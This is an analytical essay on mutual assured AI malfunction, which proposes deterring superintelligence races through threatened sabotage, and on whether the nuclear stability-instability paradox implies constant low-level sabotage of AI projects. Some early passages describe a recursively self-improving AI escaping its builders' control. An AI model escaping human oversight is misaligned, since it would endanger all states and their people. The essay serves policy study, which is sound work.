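# Mutual assured AI malfunction and sabotage below the threshold of open conflict

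## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and what lies below the threshold of open conflict?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which any state that tries to gain dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term in March 2025, both to describe the situation the great powers are already in and to propose a policy for them to maintain. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It focuses mostly on the United States and China, and treats Russia as unlikely to build superintelligence first but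 still able to sabotage another state's project.

### Deterrence and the nuclear model

Deterring a state means making an action less attractive to it by attaching a bad consequence in advance. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, breaks deterrence into parts. The deterring state needs a red line, which is an act it has said or implied it will respond to, and a threat to respond. The threat must also be credible, so the other side has to believe that the deterring state has both the means and the will to carry it out. The consequence can be denial, where the action would fail (arming an ally so that an invasion bogs down), or punishment, where the action might succeed but would leave the actor worse off (sanctions after the invasion).

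Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment. Each of two nuclear rivals could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by striking first. This depends on each side having a "second strike", a force that would survive an attack and could hit back. If one side loses that force, the other has a reason to attack. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the two superpowers in 1953 to scorpions in a bottle. Kluth applies the same image to the AI rivalry in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

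The acronym MAIM alludes to MAD, and Hendrycks said soon after publication that the likeness lies in shared vulnerability (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). The two differ in timing, because a state under MAD retaliates after an attack, while a state under MAIM strikes a rival that has attacked nobody and has only come too close to something dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, where they call the scheme preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The original paper's term, "preventive sabotage", is probably better, since a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the threat is imminent, and that states can regard a bid for total dominance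 as an act of war.

They also conclude that MAIM does not depend on attribution, which means identifying an attacker confidently enough to act. A government may give up a project because it expects someone to ruin it, even if it doesn't know who. In MIRI's terms, this is mostly deterrence by denial.

### From superintelligence to restraint

The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence less as a weapon than as a way to speed up all later weapons research. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries through means such as cyberweapons or new kinds of drone, while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A "strategic monopoly" would end nuclear deterrence as well. AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence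 that worked, would remove a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questioned why one state would get that far ahead when American and Chinese developers are, on most accounts, only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer with what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In the podcast, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class ones, each working at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that nobody can close. This was a projection some way off in early 2025, but it looks nearer now. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research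 (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

The state that starts a recursion might also lose control of it, since humans would oversee very little of the process. A system that escaped control would endanger everyone, including that state's allies. Rivals therefore have cause for alarm either way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that they may be in danger if the builder keeps control, and that all states may be in danger if it doesn't. Promises don't help much. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

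That gives rivals a motive, and they also have the means, because frontier AI is hard to hide and, so far, poorly guarded. Hendrycks and Khoja point to hardware worth billions of dollars in datacentres too large and too hot to bury easily, lax security at most companies, and a fragile supply chain for chips. For a sense of the datacentres' scale, Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports an estimate of 751 megawatts for a single site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic.

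"Superintelligence Strategy" infers from rivals' motive and means that they will disable a project that comes too close, or credibly threaten to. The last step in its argument is that a government that foresees the sabotage has less reason to spend heavily on the project, and so refrains. If every step holds, the project is deterred without any actual sabotage.

Critics have challenged the last link most. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it, since developers can go back to their last good version and start again, and that a delay is a small loss compared with the gain of world dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, objected that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this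 objection and do not insist that every state would back down. If a rival raced on, they say, other states could apply escalating interventions to show their growing alarm, and the rival would have to divert money from research into protecting itself.

This reply is reasonable, but it changes the purpose of sabotage. In the original argument, a successful threat makes sabotage unnecessary, whereas in the reply, states carry out some of it in stages to communicate with each other.

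### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts by severity, so that states can predict or signal the next step. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous with a ladder of forty-four rungs, which runs from low-level violence to nuclear attacks on civilians, according to the Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age*. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a much shorter ladder as an example, and they call an attack of any severity on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". According to MIRI's essay, escalating slowly gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures work before trying harsher ones.

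A hostile act falls below the threshold of open conflict when neither side treats it as open armed conflict.

*Espionage* is the lowest rung and is plainly below the threshold of open conflict. States spy on each other all the time and almost never go to war over it. Spying damages nothing, and it helps a government learn how far a rival has got and decide whether to escalate. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a spy who can see a rival's progress can often steal the work too, and that botched spy missions during the Cold War came close to causing dangerous escalation.

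*Covert sabotage* is damage that the attacker intends to keep hidden or at least deniable. The project fails or disappoints, and its owners either don't know why or can't prove it. This too lies below the threshold, but only because it is secret, and exposure could quickly change that. A government cannot treat an attack as war if it hasn't noticed it, and a government that only suspects an attack may prefer to keep quiet.

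Next is *overt cyberattack*, in which the attacker disrupts the project without hiding that an attack is happening, but still uses computer networks rather than explosives. This case is harder than the others and needs more discussion.

*Kinetic attack* means attack by physical force, such as a missile strike on a datacentre, and on any ordinary reading it is open conflict. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he thought such strikes would be "pretty needless", and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours deterrence and cooperation over a race, likewise notes that the proposal keeps them as a last resort. Attacks on datacentres have already occurred. Help Net Security reports that on 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI datacentre in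 the Emirates but did not strike it. Iran was already at war, however, and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The episode is therefore good evidence that datacentres are easy to hit, but not that a state at peace would hit one.

*Broader hostilities*, at the top, are attacks or threats of attack on targets unrelated to AI. According to MIRI's essay, this is where denial turns into punishment, because the attacker is no longer just stopping the project.

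Hendrycks and colleagues mark covert, overt and kinetic thresholds on their diagram of the ladder, but none of these quite settles where open conflict begins. The middle rung is hard to place because an overt cyberattack is public, unlike sabotage, but usually bloodless, unlike a missile strike. Experts place it very differently. Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, sets out a similar ladder in a 2026 report, "Superpowers and AGI". In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks on a rival's most advanced AI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", whereas bombing would cross a major threshold. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not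 said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and Hendrycks and Khoja count this vagueness as an advantage because no rival seems to want to find out where the line is.

So the same category of act can range from something a government might tolerate to something it might answer with nuclear weapons. Much of the difference depends on what else the act disables. Hendrycks observed in the podcast that disabling a power plant would anger the victim much more if the plant also supplied cities. The rest depends on perception, as Kahn argued about escalation in general. If the threshold depends on how both sides treat an act, the attacker can choose the act but cannot decide alone whether it crosses the threshold, because that also depends on the victim, who may not judge the act until after assessing the damage.

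*Against racing to AGI* argues that if defences improved until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. On that view, mutual assured AI malfunction is safer when covert sabotage remains possible.

### Forecast and policy

The proposal combines a descriptive claim, that states are in this situation whether they like it or not, with a normative claim, that they should maintain it. Someone could easily accept one and reject the other.

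*Superintelligence Strategy* varies in how strongly it claims that MAIM describes the world today. The abstract says MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", while the executive summary says the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the related TIME article for the general public, predicts that MAIM will become the default as governments become aware of it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not saying that China already thought this way. The paper also varies on how rivals respond to a bid for dominance: the abstract says they meet it with sabotage, while the summary says they "may threaten" sabotage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, takes the stronger reading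 and treats MAIM as a forecast that countries will use force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, leaves open whether such a regime would hold AI back through actual sabotage or the threat alone.

The strongest version of the claim is hard to square with how governments behave. If fear of sabotage already restrained the superpowers, their behavior should show it, but Kluth quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." In a 2025 essay, MIRI asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. A defender could answer that no project had yet crossed the line that matters, so there was nothing to deter, or that the sabotage was happening covertly. Either could be true, though the second answer makes the claim nearly impossible to test. It is easier to defend a more modest version, in which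 the vulnerability exists now but the shared expectation that would turn it into deterrence is still forming. Stokes's report is one sign that this expectation is forming, at least in Washington. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported in September that the report calls on the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development.

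"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states should maintain this mutual vulnerability instead of trying to escape it. The paper does not advocate attacks, and holds that a clear threat should make them unnecessary. It warns that without active management, the situation would lead to panicky and badly aimed preemption. States should therefore explain their escalation ladders to one another, expand their means of cyberattack, build datacentres far from cities, and open them to some form of inspection. They should also learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a datacentre that merely runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation, which in effect asks each side to stay somewhat easy to sabotage.

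MAIM's proponents don't expect it to last. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* ends with the hope that a calmer period would allow recursion to proceed slowly under multilateral supervision, with the benefits shared through negotiation.

Those years could involve little sabotage or a great deal of it. In tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. The essay calls this dynamic stable but notes that the sample is small. Scholars of nuclear rivalry describe a similar pattern, the stability-instability paradox, in which states that reliably deter all-out war may feel freer to fight at lower levels. Nuclear deterrence has failed when a state fires its weapons, but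 it is much less clear what to conclude when a state under MAIM quietly damages a rival's project. The sabotage could mean that the threat did not work, it could be a side effect of deterring open conflict, or it could be how the regime normally operates, with each side repeatedly slowing the other a little.

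## What does the stability-instability paradox claim, and does the nuclear record support it?

The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the paradox in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". He distinguished the balance of nuclear forces between nuclear rivals from the balance of their conventional (non-nuclear) forces. His central claim, quoted in *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021), was that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance". Robert Jervis, another scholar of deterrence, restated the claim in the 1980s, saying that the more stable things are at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable they become at lower levels of violence.

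Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, defines "stability" in the paradox as a low probability that a conventional war will turn nuclear, and adds that the leaders' own estimate of that probability is what counts. A rivalry can therefore be stable in this sense even if soldiers regularly die in conventional fighting.

### Why a safe nuclear balance could encourage smaller wars

Suppose a government wants to seize a disputed province from a rival, and both have nuclear weapons. By far the greatest danger in trying is that the fighting ends in a nuclear exchange. If the government is certain that its rival would never choose that over losing a province, because the choice would be suicidal, it no longer has that reason to hold back. It would still suffer the ordinary losses of a war, but some wars would become worth starting.

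Cold War strategists worried about this in Europe. The United States had threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons because it believed the Soviet army was stronger. As the Soviet arsenal grew, that threat became harder to believe, since carrying it out would have meant losing American cities to defend France or Germany. Kapur notes that Nikita Khrushchev used this argument when threatening Berlin between 1958 and 1962. Washington responded by making escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire, so that their deaths would draw the United States into the war, and put short-range nuclear weapons near the likely front. Kroenig and Trager (2015) point out in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that American strategists were in effect calling for less stability, though they preferred to speak of "coupling" a European war to a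 global one.

Kroenig and Trager also turned the argument into a formal game. Two states divide something worth 1, and State 1 holds a share *q*. If State 1 starts a conventional war, it wins everything with probability *p* and suffers damage worth *c*, win or lose, so the war is worth *p − c* to it. Suppose State 1 holds 0.4, has a 60 per cent chance of winning and would suffer damage worth 0.1. The war is then worth 0.5, more than the 0.4 it already holds, so it attacks.

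But once a conventional war has begun, each side must decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. If either state could destroy most of the other's arsenal by striking first, the vulnerable one would rather launch than lose its weapons. Both states know this, so they expect any war between them to turn nuclear. State 1 then compares its 0.4 with a nuclear war and leaves things as they are. If both arsenals can survive a first strike, the fear of nuclear escalation goes away and State 1 attacks.

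This result assumes that nuclear war starts only when a government chooses it. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that an unstable nuclear balance can produce more conventional war if nuclear war can instead break out by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets worse. They think such cases are exceptional, but other scholars think the best-known modern case is one of them.

### The rival reading: violence that works because it is dangerous

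The economist Thomas Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, but it can still start or continue a confrontation that might escalate into one. Its opponent may back down because neither side fully controls what happens.

Kapur applied this kind of reasoning to Pakistan, whose army is weaker than India's. If there were no chance of a conventional war turning nuclear, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would not protect it, and India could answer any provocation with its whole army. A stable balance should therefore make Pakistan cautious and India bold. Instead, Kapur saw Pakistani soldiers and proxies repeatedly cross into Indian-held territory while India declined to strike back across the border. He argued that a small attack is unlikely to lead straight to nuclear war, but a full-scale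 Indian response might. That danger holds India back and gives Pakistan room for limited attacks. It also brings in foreign mediators, who might give Pakistan a better settlement than it could win alone.

In Kapur's survey of the literature, scholars who blamed the stability-instability paradox for violence in South Asia used the term for two different arguments. Some attributed the violence to fear of nuclear escalation, and others to the absence of that fear.

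In Robert Powell's 2015 model, as Bailo and Goldsmith explain it, the risk of nuclear war can help a weak state. A challenger decides how much force to use. More force improves its chances if the war stays limited, but also raises the risk of nuclear war. When the situation is unstable, a strong state that cares only moderately about the issue will hold back much of its strength, and a weak state that cares intensely can take advantage. Without nuclear risk, the strong state would win. Powell saw this as a reason for weak states to acquire nuclear weapons, which make the outcome depend on resolve rather than strength.

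On Snyder's reading, the attacker should usually be the side with the stronger army, because it gains most from a war that stays conventional, and the victim need not hold back for fear of nuclear escalation. Kapur instead expects the weaker side to attack and the stronger one to restrain itself. Making nuclear escalation less likely would therefore encourage small wars if Snyder is right, but discourage them if Kapur is right, at least in rivalries like the one between India and Pakistan. Kapur adds, however, that nobody would risk even a skirmish if it were likely to go nuclear at once.

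There may also be less violence than either reading suggests. According to Bailo and Goldsmith, Jervis himself came to doubt the paradox because a challenger could never be sure that the situation would stay under control. A limited war is also hard to win. In *Threading the Needle* (2025), a theory of how states use conventional force in nuclear crises, the challenger must win while obeying limits that make winning harder, so successes should be rare.

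### Kargil and May 2025

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, about 1,500 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. From positions in the mountains around Kargil, they threatened India's main supply route in the far north. Indian troops had driven them back by early July, largely by attacking uphill under fire. India had ordered its troops not to cross the Line of Control, even though doing so might have cut off the Pakistani positions from behind.

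Many scholars treat Kargil as the standard example of the paradox because a small war followed so soon after the tests. But the weaker side attacked and the stronger one limited its response, so the war fits Snyder's reading badly and Kapur's much better.

Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College argues in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* that neither side's decisions at Kargil need a nuclear explanation. Four Pakistani generals planned the operation, and the researchers with the best access to them concluded that they acted "as if they lived in a pre-nuclear, conventional world". Pervez Musharraf, one of the army's most experienced mountain officers, had been pushing a similar plan for years and became head of the army in October 1998. India had widened the war in 1965 after some 30,000 Pakistanis crossed into Kashmir, but the force at Kargil was a twentieth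 of that size, and India only wanted its territory back.

Historians may never settle why Indian leaders held back. Bailo and Goldsmith note that Kapur's later work cites V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the conflict, who said that India stayed on its side of the Line of Control mainly out of concern for world opinion. Šumit Ganguly, another specialist on the region, rejects that explanation and infers that India was deterred by Pakistan's arsenal, though he concedes that no public statement proves it. Malik's account seems to support Pegahi's argument more than Kapur's original one. At most, Kargil shows that two nuclear states can fight a war and keep it limited.

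After an attack at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, which India blamed on Pakistan, India struck targets inside Pakistan itself in May 2025, and Pakistan retaliated. A commentary in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, explains India's policy in almost the same terms as Snyder's. It argues that India accepts that deterrence works at the nuclear level and is testing how much force it can use below Pakistan's nuclear threshold. In this case, it is the stronger state that is using the room for conventional force that nuclear stability creates. Stratheia's *Deterrence Escalation Control in the 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, a Pakistani commentary, disputes that the strikes achieved their aim and argues that they emboldened Pakistan to respond forcefully.

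Kapur's reading also has some support. If Pakistan backed the Pahalgam attackers, the weaker side started the crisis, betting that India would not dare to go too far. Stratheia's *Pakistan's Stability-Instability Paradox* rejects India's accusation of Pakistani backing as unproven. It also describes a pattern in which the United States ends crises between the two countries by arranging a ceasefire, the kind of outside involvement Kapur expected to benefit Pakistan.

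Park argues in *Nuclear Opportunism* that the conflicts of 2025 show that nuclear weapons now embolden states to use limited force. That claim seems too strong. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons in 1999 and 2025, but India stayed out of Pakistani territory in 1999 and struck it in 2025, so something other than the weapons must have changed. Perhaps Indian leaders had come to see escalation as less likely, which would fit Snyder's reading. But unless someone measured their beliefs before the strikes, an analyst could use the same explanation for either restraint or boldness after the fact.

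Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists three wars between India and Pakistan before their 1998 nuclear tests. Since the tests, the two countries have fought at Kargil and gone through crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, none of which grew into a full-scale war. This pattern seems to fit the paradox, but by 1998 they had been fighting over Kashmir for half a century, and they would probably have kept quarrelling without nuclear weapons. Researchers have compared many pairs of states to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the quarrel.

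### What the statistics show

Most of these studies use a list of "militarized interstate disputes", which range from threats and shows of force to fighting and war. Each observation is one pair of states in one year. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) used pairs from the whole international system and found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that such pairs took more risks in lesser disputes. These results seemed to confirm both halves of the paradox.

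The estimated drop in war was suspiciously large. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, gives Rauchhaus's 95 per cent confidence interval, in which pairs of states without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than pairs with them. The estimate suffered from a problem statisticians call separation, because the data contained no war between two nuclear states. An ordinary statistical model does not produce a stable estimate in that case, since pushing the odds of war closer to zero always fits the data slightly better.

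Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed the question with a technique called Firth logit, which keeps the estimate finite. Steward reports their results in two versions. When Kargil doesn't count as a war, the odds of war are 1.6 times as high for pairs without nuclear weapons as for nuclear pairs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 30. When Kargil does count, the ratio falls to 0.47, with an interval from 0.08 to 3. (The caption of Steward's table reverses the ratio, but an extra war between nuclear states can only make nuclear pairs look more warlike, as it does here.)

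So the best estimate changes direction depending on whether researchers classify the Kargil conflict as a war. The usual threshold is 1,000 battle deaths. Pegahi estimates about 700 deaths at Kargil, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source, counts more than 1,000.

Bell and Miller concluded that nuclear pairs are not significantly less likely to fight wars, but there are too few wars and too few nuclear pairs to tell whether nuclear weapons make a difference. The interval of 0.09 to 30 is compatible with nuclear weapons making war thirty times rarer or eleven times more common.

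Bell and Miller's result on minor conflict bears directly on the paradox. They explained on a London School of Economics blog (2013) that nuclear pairs do not appear to fight more at low levels once the analysis accounts for how much they fought before they had the weapons. This correction is sensible because states often seek nuclear weapons in response to a dangerous enemy. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict in pairs where only one side has nuclear weapons, and thought the most likely reason was that nuclear states widen their interests and so get into disputes with new countries. A later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, found that the emboldening effect in their data was not robust to other ways of handling the differences between pairs.

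Bailo and Goldsmith object to this approach, whichever answer it gives. Of the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs in their data, most resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight and no prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons. Researchers can learn very little from such pairs about what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. The nuclear pairs also differ widely from one another. On Bailo and Goldsmith's index of conflict (zero means no dispute), the 44 nuclear pairs average 0.25 and the non-nuclear pairs 0.01. But 25 of those 44 had no conflict at all, while India and Pakistan averaged 3.54. These figures imply that India and Pakistan account for roughly a third of all the conflict between nuclear states.

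They instead built an artificial comparison for each rivalry. They weighted pairs of states that were not both nuclear powers so that the blend matched the rivalry's history of conflict up to the year in which both sides had nuclear weapons. After that year, the blend estimates what would have happened if the two rivals had not both had nuclear weapons. The comparison for India and Pakistan was mostly Egypt and Israel (57 per cent) and Greece and Turkey (32 per cent).

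They could test three rivalries this way. Conflict between India and Pakistan jumped well above the stand-in after 1990, when, by the study's dating, Pakistan became a nuclear power. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the stand-in after 1988. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than the stand-in after 2006, although the data covered only four years. The results therefore support the paradox in one case out of three, the same case that had led scholars to believe in it. Powell's model does better because it can explain why China and India, who cared little about their border dispute by then, did not fight more. But it also implies more conflict between North Korea and the United States, which Bailo and Goldsmith did not find.

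These studies all compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, whereas Snyder's claim was about how stable the nuclear balance is. Kroenig and Trager tested that claim more directly by looking only at pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Moving from an unstable to a stable balance was associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a dispute.

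This is the strongest statistical support for Snyder, but it comes from an unpublished draft and rests on 46 disputes, some of which may have involved only threats. States that can reach each other with nuclear weapons also tend to be neighbours or superpowers, which have the most to quarrel about. Kroenig and Trager controlled for other causes of conflict and found no sign that states had built stable balances because they expected to fight, but with so few disputes it is hard to rule out every other explanation.

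### Fighting somewhere else

A state that is afraid to fight its rival directly can fight through proxies. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but they supported opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola, Nicaragua and Afghanistan, sometimes with their own troops and sometimes only with money and weapons. On this view, nuclear deterrence kept the peace in Europe but shifted the violence to other regions, where the people living there suffered it.

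The usual statistics leave out indirect conflict, so a war in Angola does not count as a dispute between Washington and Moscow. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that this omission explains why earlier studies disagree. They added a measure of indirect conflict and found it significantly more likely between states that both have nuclear weapons. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode about their article, extends the argument from proxy wars to covert action and cyber operations, which makes it more relevant to sabotage than a count of border clashes.

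It is still unclear how much of the indirect conflict was due to nuclear weapons. Most nuclear states are also large powers with interests on several continents, and such powers sponsored foreign wars long before 1945. The Korean War also began too early for mutual assured destruction to have made it seem safe to start. It broke out in 1950, only a year after the first Soviet nuclear test and about a decade before the Soviet Union had a force that could survive an American first strike. Mutual assured destruction is more likely to have contributed to the later wars in Angola and Afghanistan.

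### Why the United States and China might differ from the Cold War superpowers

Snyder's reasoning grew out of the fear that a nuclear stalemate would let the Soviet Union attack Western Europe. It never attacked, even after the stalemate was secure. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, offer an explanation that is consistent with the paradox, and conclude that limited war is more likely in maritime East Asia than it was in Cold War Europe.

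Hiim and Tunsjø think the difference is mainly geography, as they explain in a shorter version for Lawfare, *The Geography of a U.S.-China War*. Central Europe was small and crowded, with military targets close to cities. NATO would have needed hundreds of battlefield nuclear weapons to stop the Soviet tanks, and a million people or more would have died. Leaders on both sides understood that no war there would stay limited, so a stable nuclear balance gave neither a safe way to fight. Because Taiwan is an island, the United States and China could each believe that a war would stay confined to it and the surrounding sea and air. The United States also has less at stake there than it had in Europe and keeps no trip-wire force on the island, so Chinese leaders might convince themselves that the United States would stay out. Hiim and Tunsjø also expect the threshold for using a few nuclear weapons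 to be lower around Taiwan, since some targets, such as warships, are far from any city.

On this account, a secure nuclear balance encourages smaller wars only where both sides can see how a war would stay small. This condition is plausible and would explain why Europe stayed peaceful while Kashmir did not. But it was added after the fact to explain why a war didn't happen, and the war it predicts, over Taiwan, hasn't happened either.

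The mechanism is hard to dispute, since removing the worst possible outcome of a fight makes some fights more attractive. But nobody has reliably measured how strong the effect is, and it may be weak or absent in most nuclear rivalries. Forecasters can therefore apply the reasoning to AI projects, but they can't use the nuclear record to estimate the size of the effect. Applying the reasoning also requires care, because Snyder assumed that the deterrent threat was different from the lesser violence, and under mutual assured AI malfunction both are sabotage.

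## Does the paradox apply when the deterrent threat is itself sabotage?

Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens a nuclear strike, which is at the top of the escalation ladder, and neither carries it out. Snyder's paradox is about what they do lower down, such as raiding a border or arming rebels, which nobody could confuse with a nuclear strike. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the mildest forms of the threatened sabotage are already below the threshold of open conflict. If one state quietly corrupts another's training run, it could be carrying out its deterrent threat or doing the kind of low-level harm that the paradox predicts, and the damage would look the same in either case.

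Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see these low rungs as useful. They advise expanding cyberattack arsenals partly because they expect some attacks to bring "minimal diplomatic fallout". Such a threat is much easier to believe than America's promise to risk its own cities for Europe, because a government would readily order a deniable cyberattack, but that same readiness might lead it to order many. IAPS points out that cyberattacks are already normal between states, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour.

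The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. The superpowers avoided open war during the Cold War because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first for as long as it lasts. If that is right, MAIM does not provide the stability at the highest level of conflict that Snyder's argument assumes.

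The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so mutual assured destruction (MAD) could provide the stability that the paradox requires. Each might sabotage the other's AI projects because it is confident that the victim won't start a nuclear war over a ruined training run. This would be Snyder's paradox in its ordinary form, with AI projects as another target for attacks below the nuclear threshold.

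The main motive for sabotage is the fear that a rival's AI will end nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that it won't, because a defender can hide and move its weapons, use decoys, or smuggle bombs past a missile shield, and no attacker could test a disarming strike in advance. If governments believe Fearon, sabotage looks fairly safe, but they have less reason to attempt it, whereas governments that don't believe him have an urgent reason to attempt it just when nuclear deterrence seems to be failing. The paradox fits best when a government fears "subnuclear dominance" but still trusts its nuclear weapons to prevent an invasion.

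Fearon also describes an effect that runs in the opposite direction to Snyder's. A government that suspects a rival has penetrated its military networks can't be sure that a complicated operation will work. If both sides have this doubt, Fearon thinks it could be a "mild force for peace", since it makes starting anything riskier. Low-level hostility would then add to stability at higher levels of conflict. But this depends on both sides having roughly equal doubt. A side that could clean its own networks while disabling its rival's would be bolder.

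### Two routes to constant sabotage

MAIM could lead to constant sabotage in two different ways. Deterrence might prevent the most serious escalation, so that rivals feel safe harming each other in lesser ways, which is the paradox in the strict sense. Or it might fail to stop a state from racing for superintelligence, so that its rivals carry out their threats, starting with those that take the fewest resources.

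These routes lead to different targets. A state that sabotages because it feels safe will attack whatever it gains from damaging, including a commercial competitor's harmless project, whereas a state enforcing a red line can be expected to attack only dangerous projects and to stop once those projects do. The remedies also differ, because greater fear of escalation would discourage a state that feels safe but might do little to discourage one that believes its survival is at stake.

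How to describe the second route depends on the definition of deterrence. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes the usual Western view, which comes from Schelling, that deterrence preserves the status quo by threat and has failed if a state has to use force. Getting a rival to stop something it has already begun is "compellence", which can include limited force. Since both countries are already developing AI, much of what sabotage is meant to do under MAIM seems closer to compellence. Russian strategists, according to Lonergan, tend to see deterrence as a continuum that covers both peace and war. A Russian official might therefore think MAIM was working after an attack on a datacentre that an American official took as proof of its collapse.

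The most explicit forecast gives actual attacks a substantial probability. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS review, estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The whole sequence therefore has about a 25 per cent chance. The first two steps alone have a 42 per cent chance, so by these estimates damaging attacks are considerably more likely than a successful outcome. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously as a forecast and still expect plenty of sabotage.

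### Would a state stop in order to avoid being stopped?

The simplest reason to expect deterrence to fail is the objection that halting leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published a week after the proposal, raises this objection.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, that finishing the project will cost another 5, and that rivals have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it by sabotage. Halting is worth 0. Racing is worth 5 on average, because a one in ten chance of winning 100 is worth 10 and finishing costs 5. The state therefore races, even though it expects to fail. With these figures, the threat deters the state only if sabotage has a more than 95 per cent chance of success.

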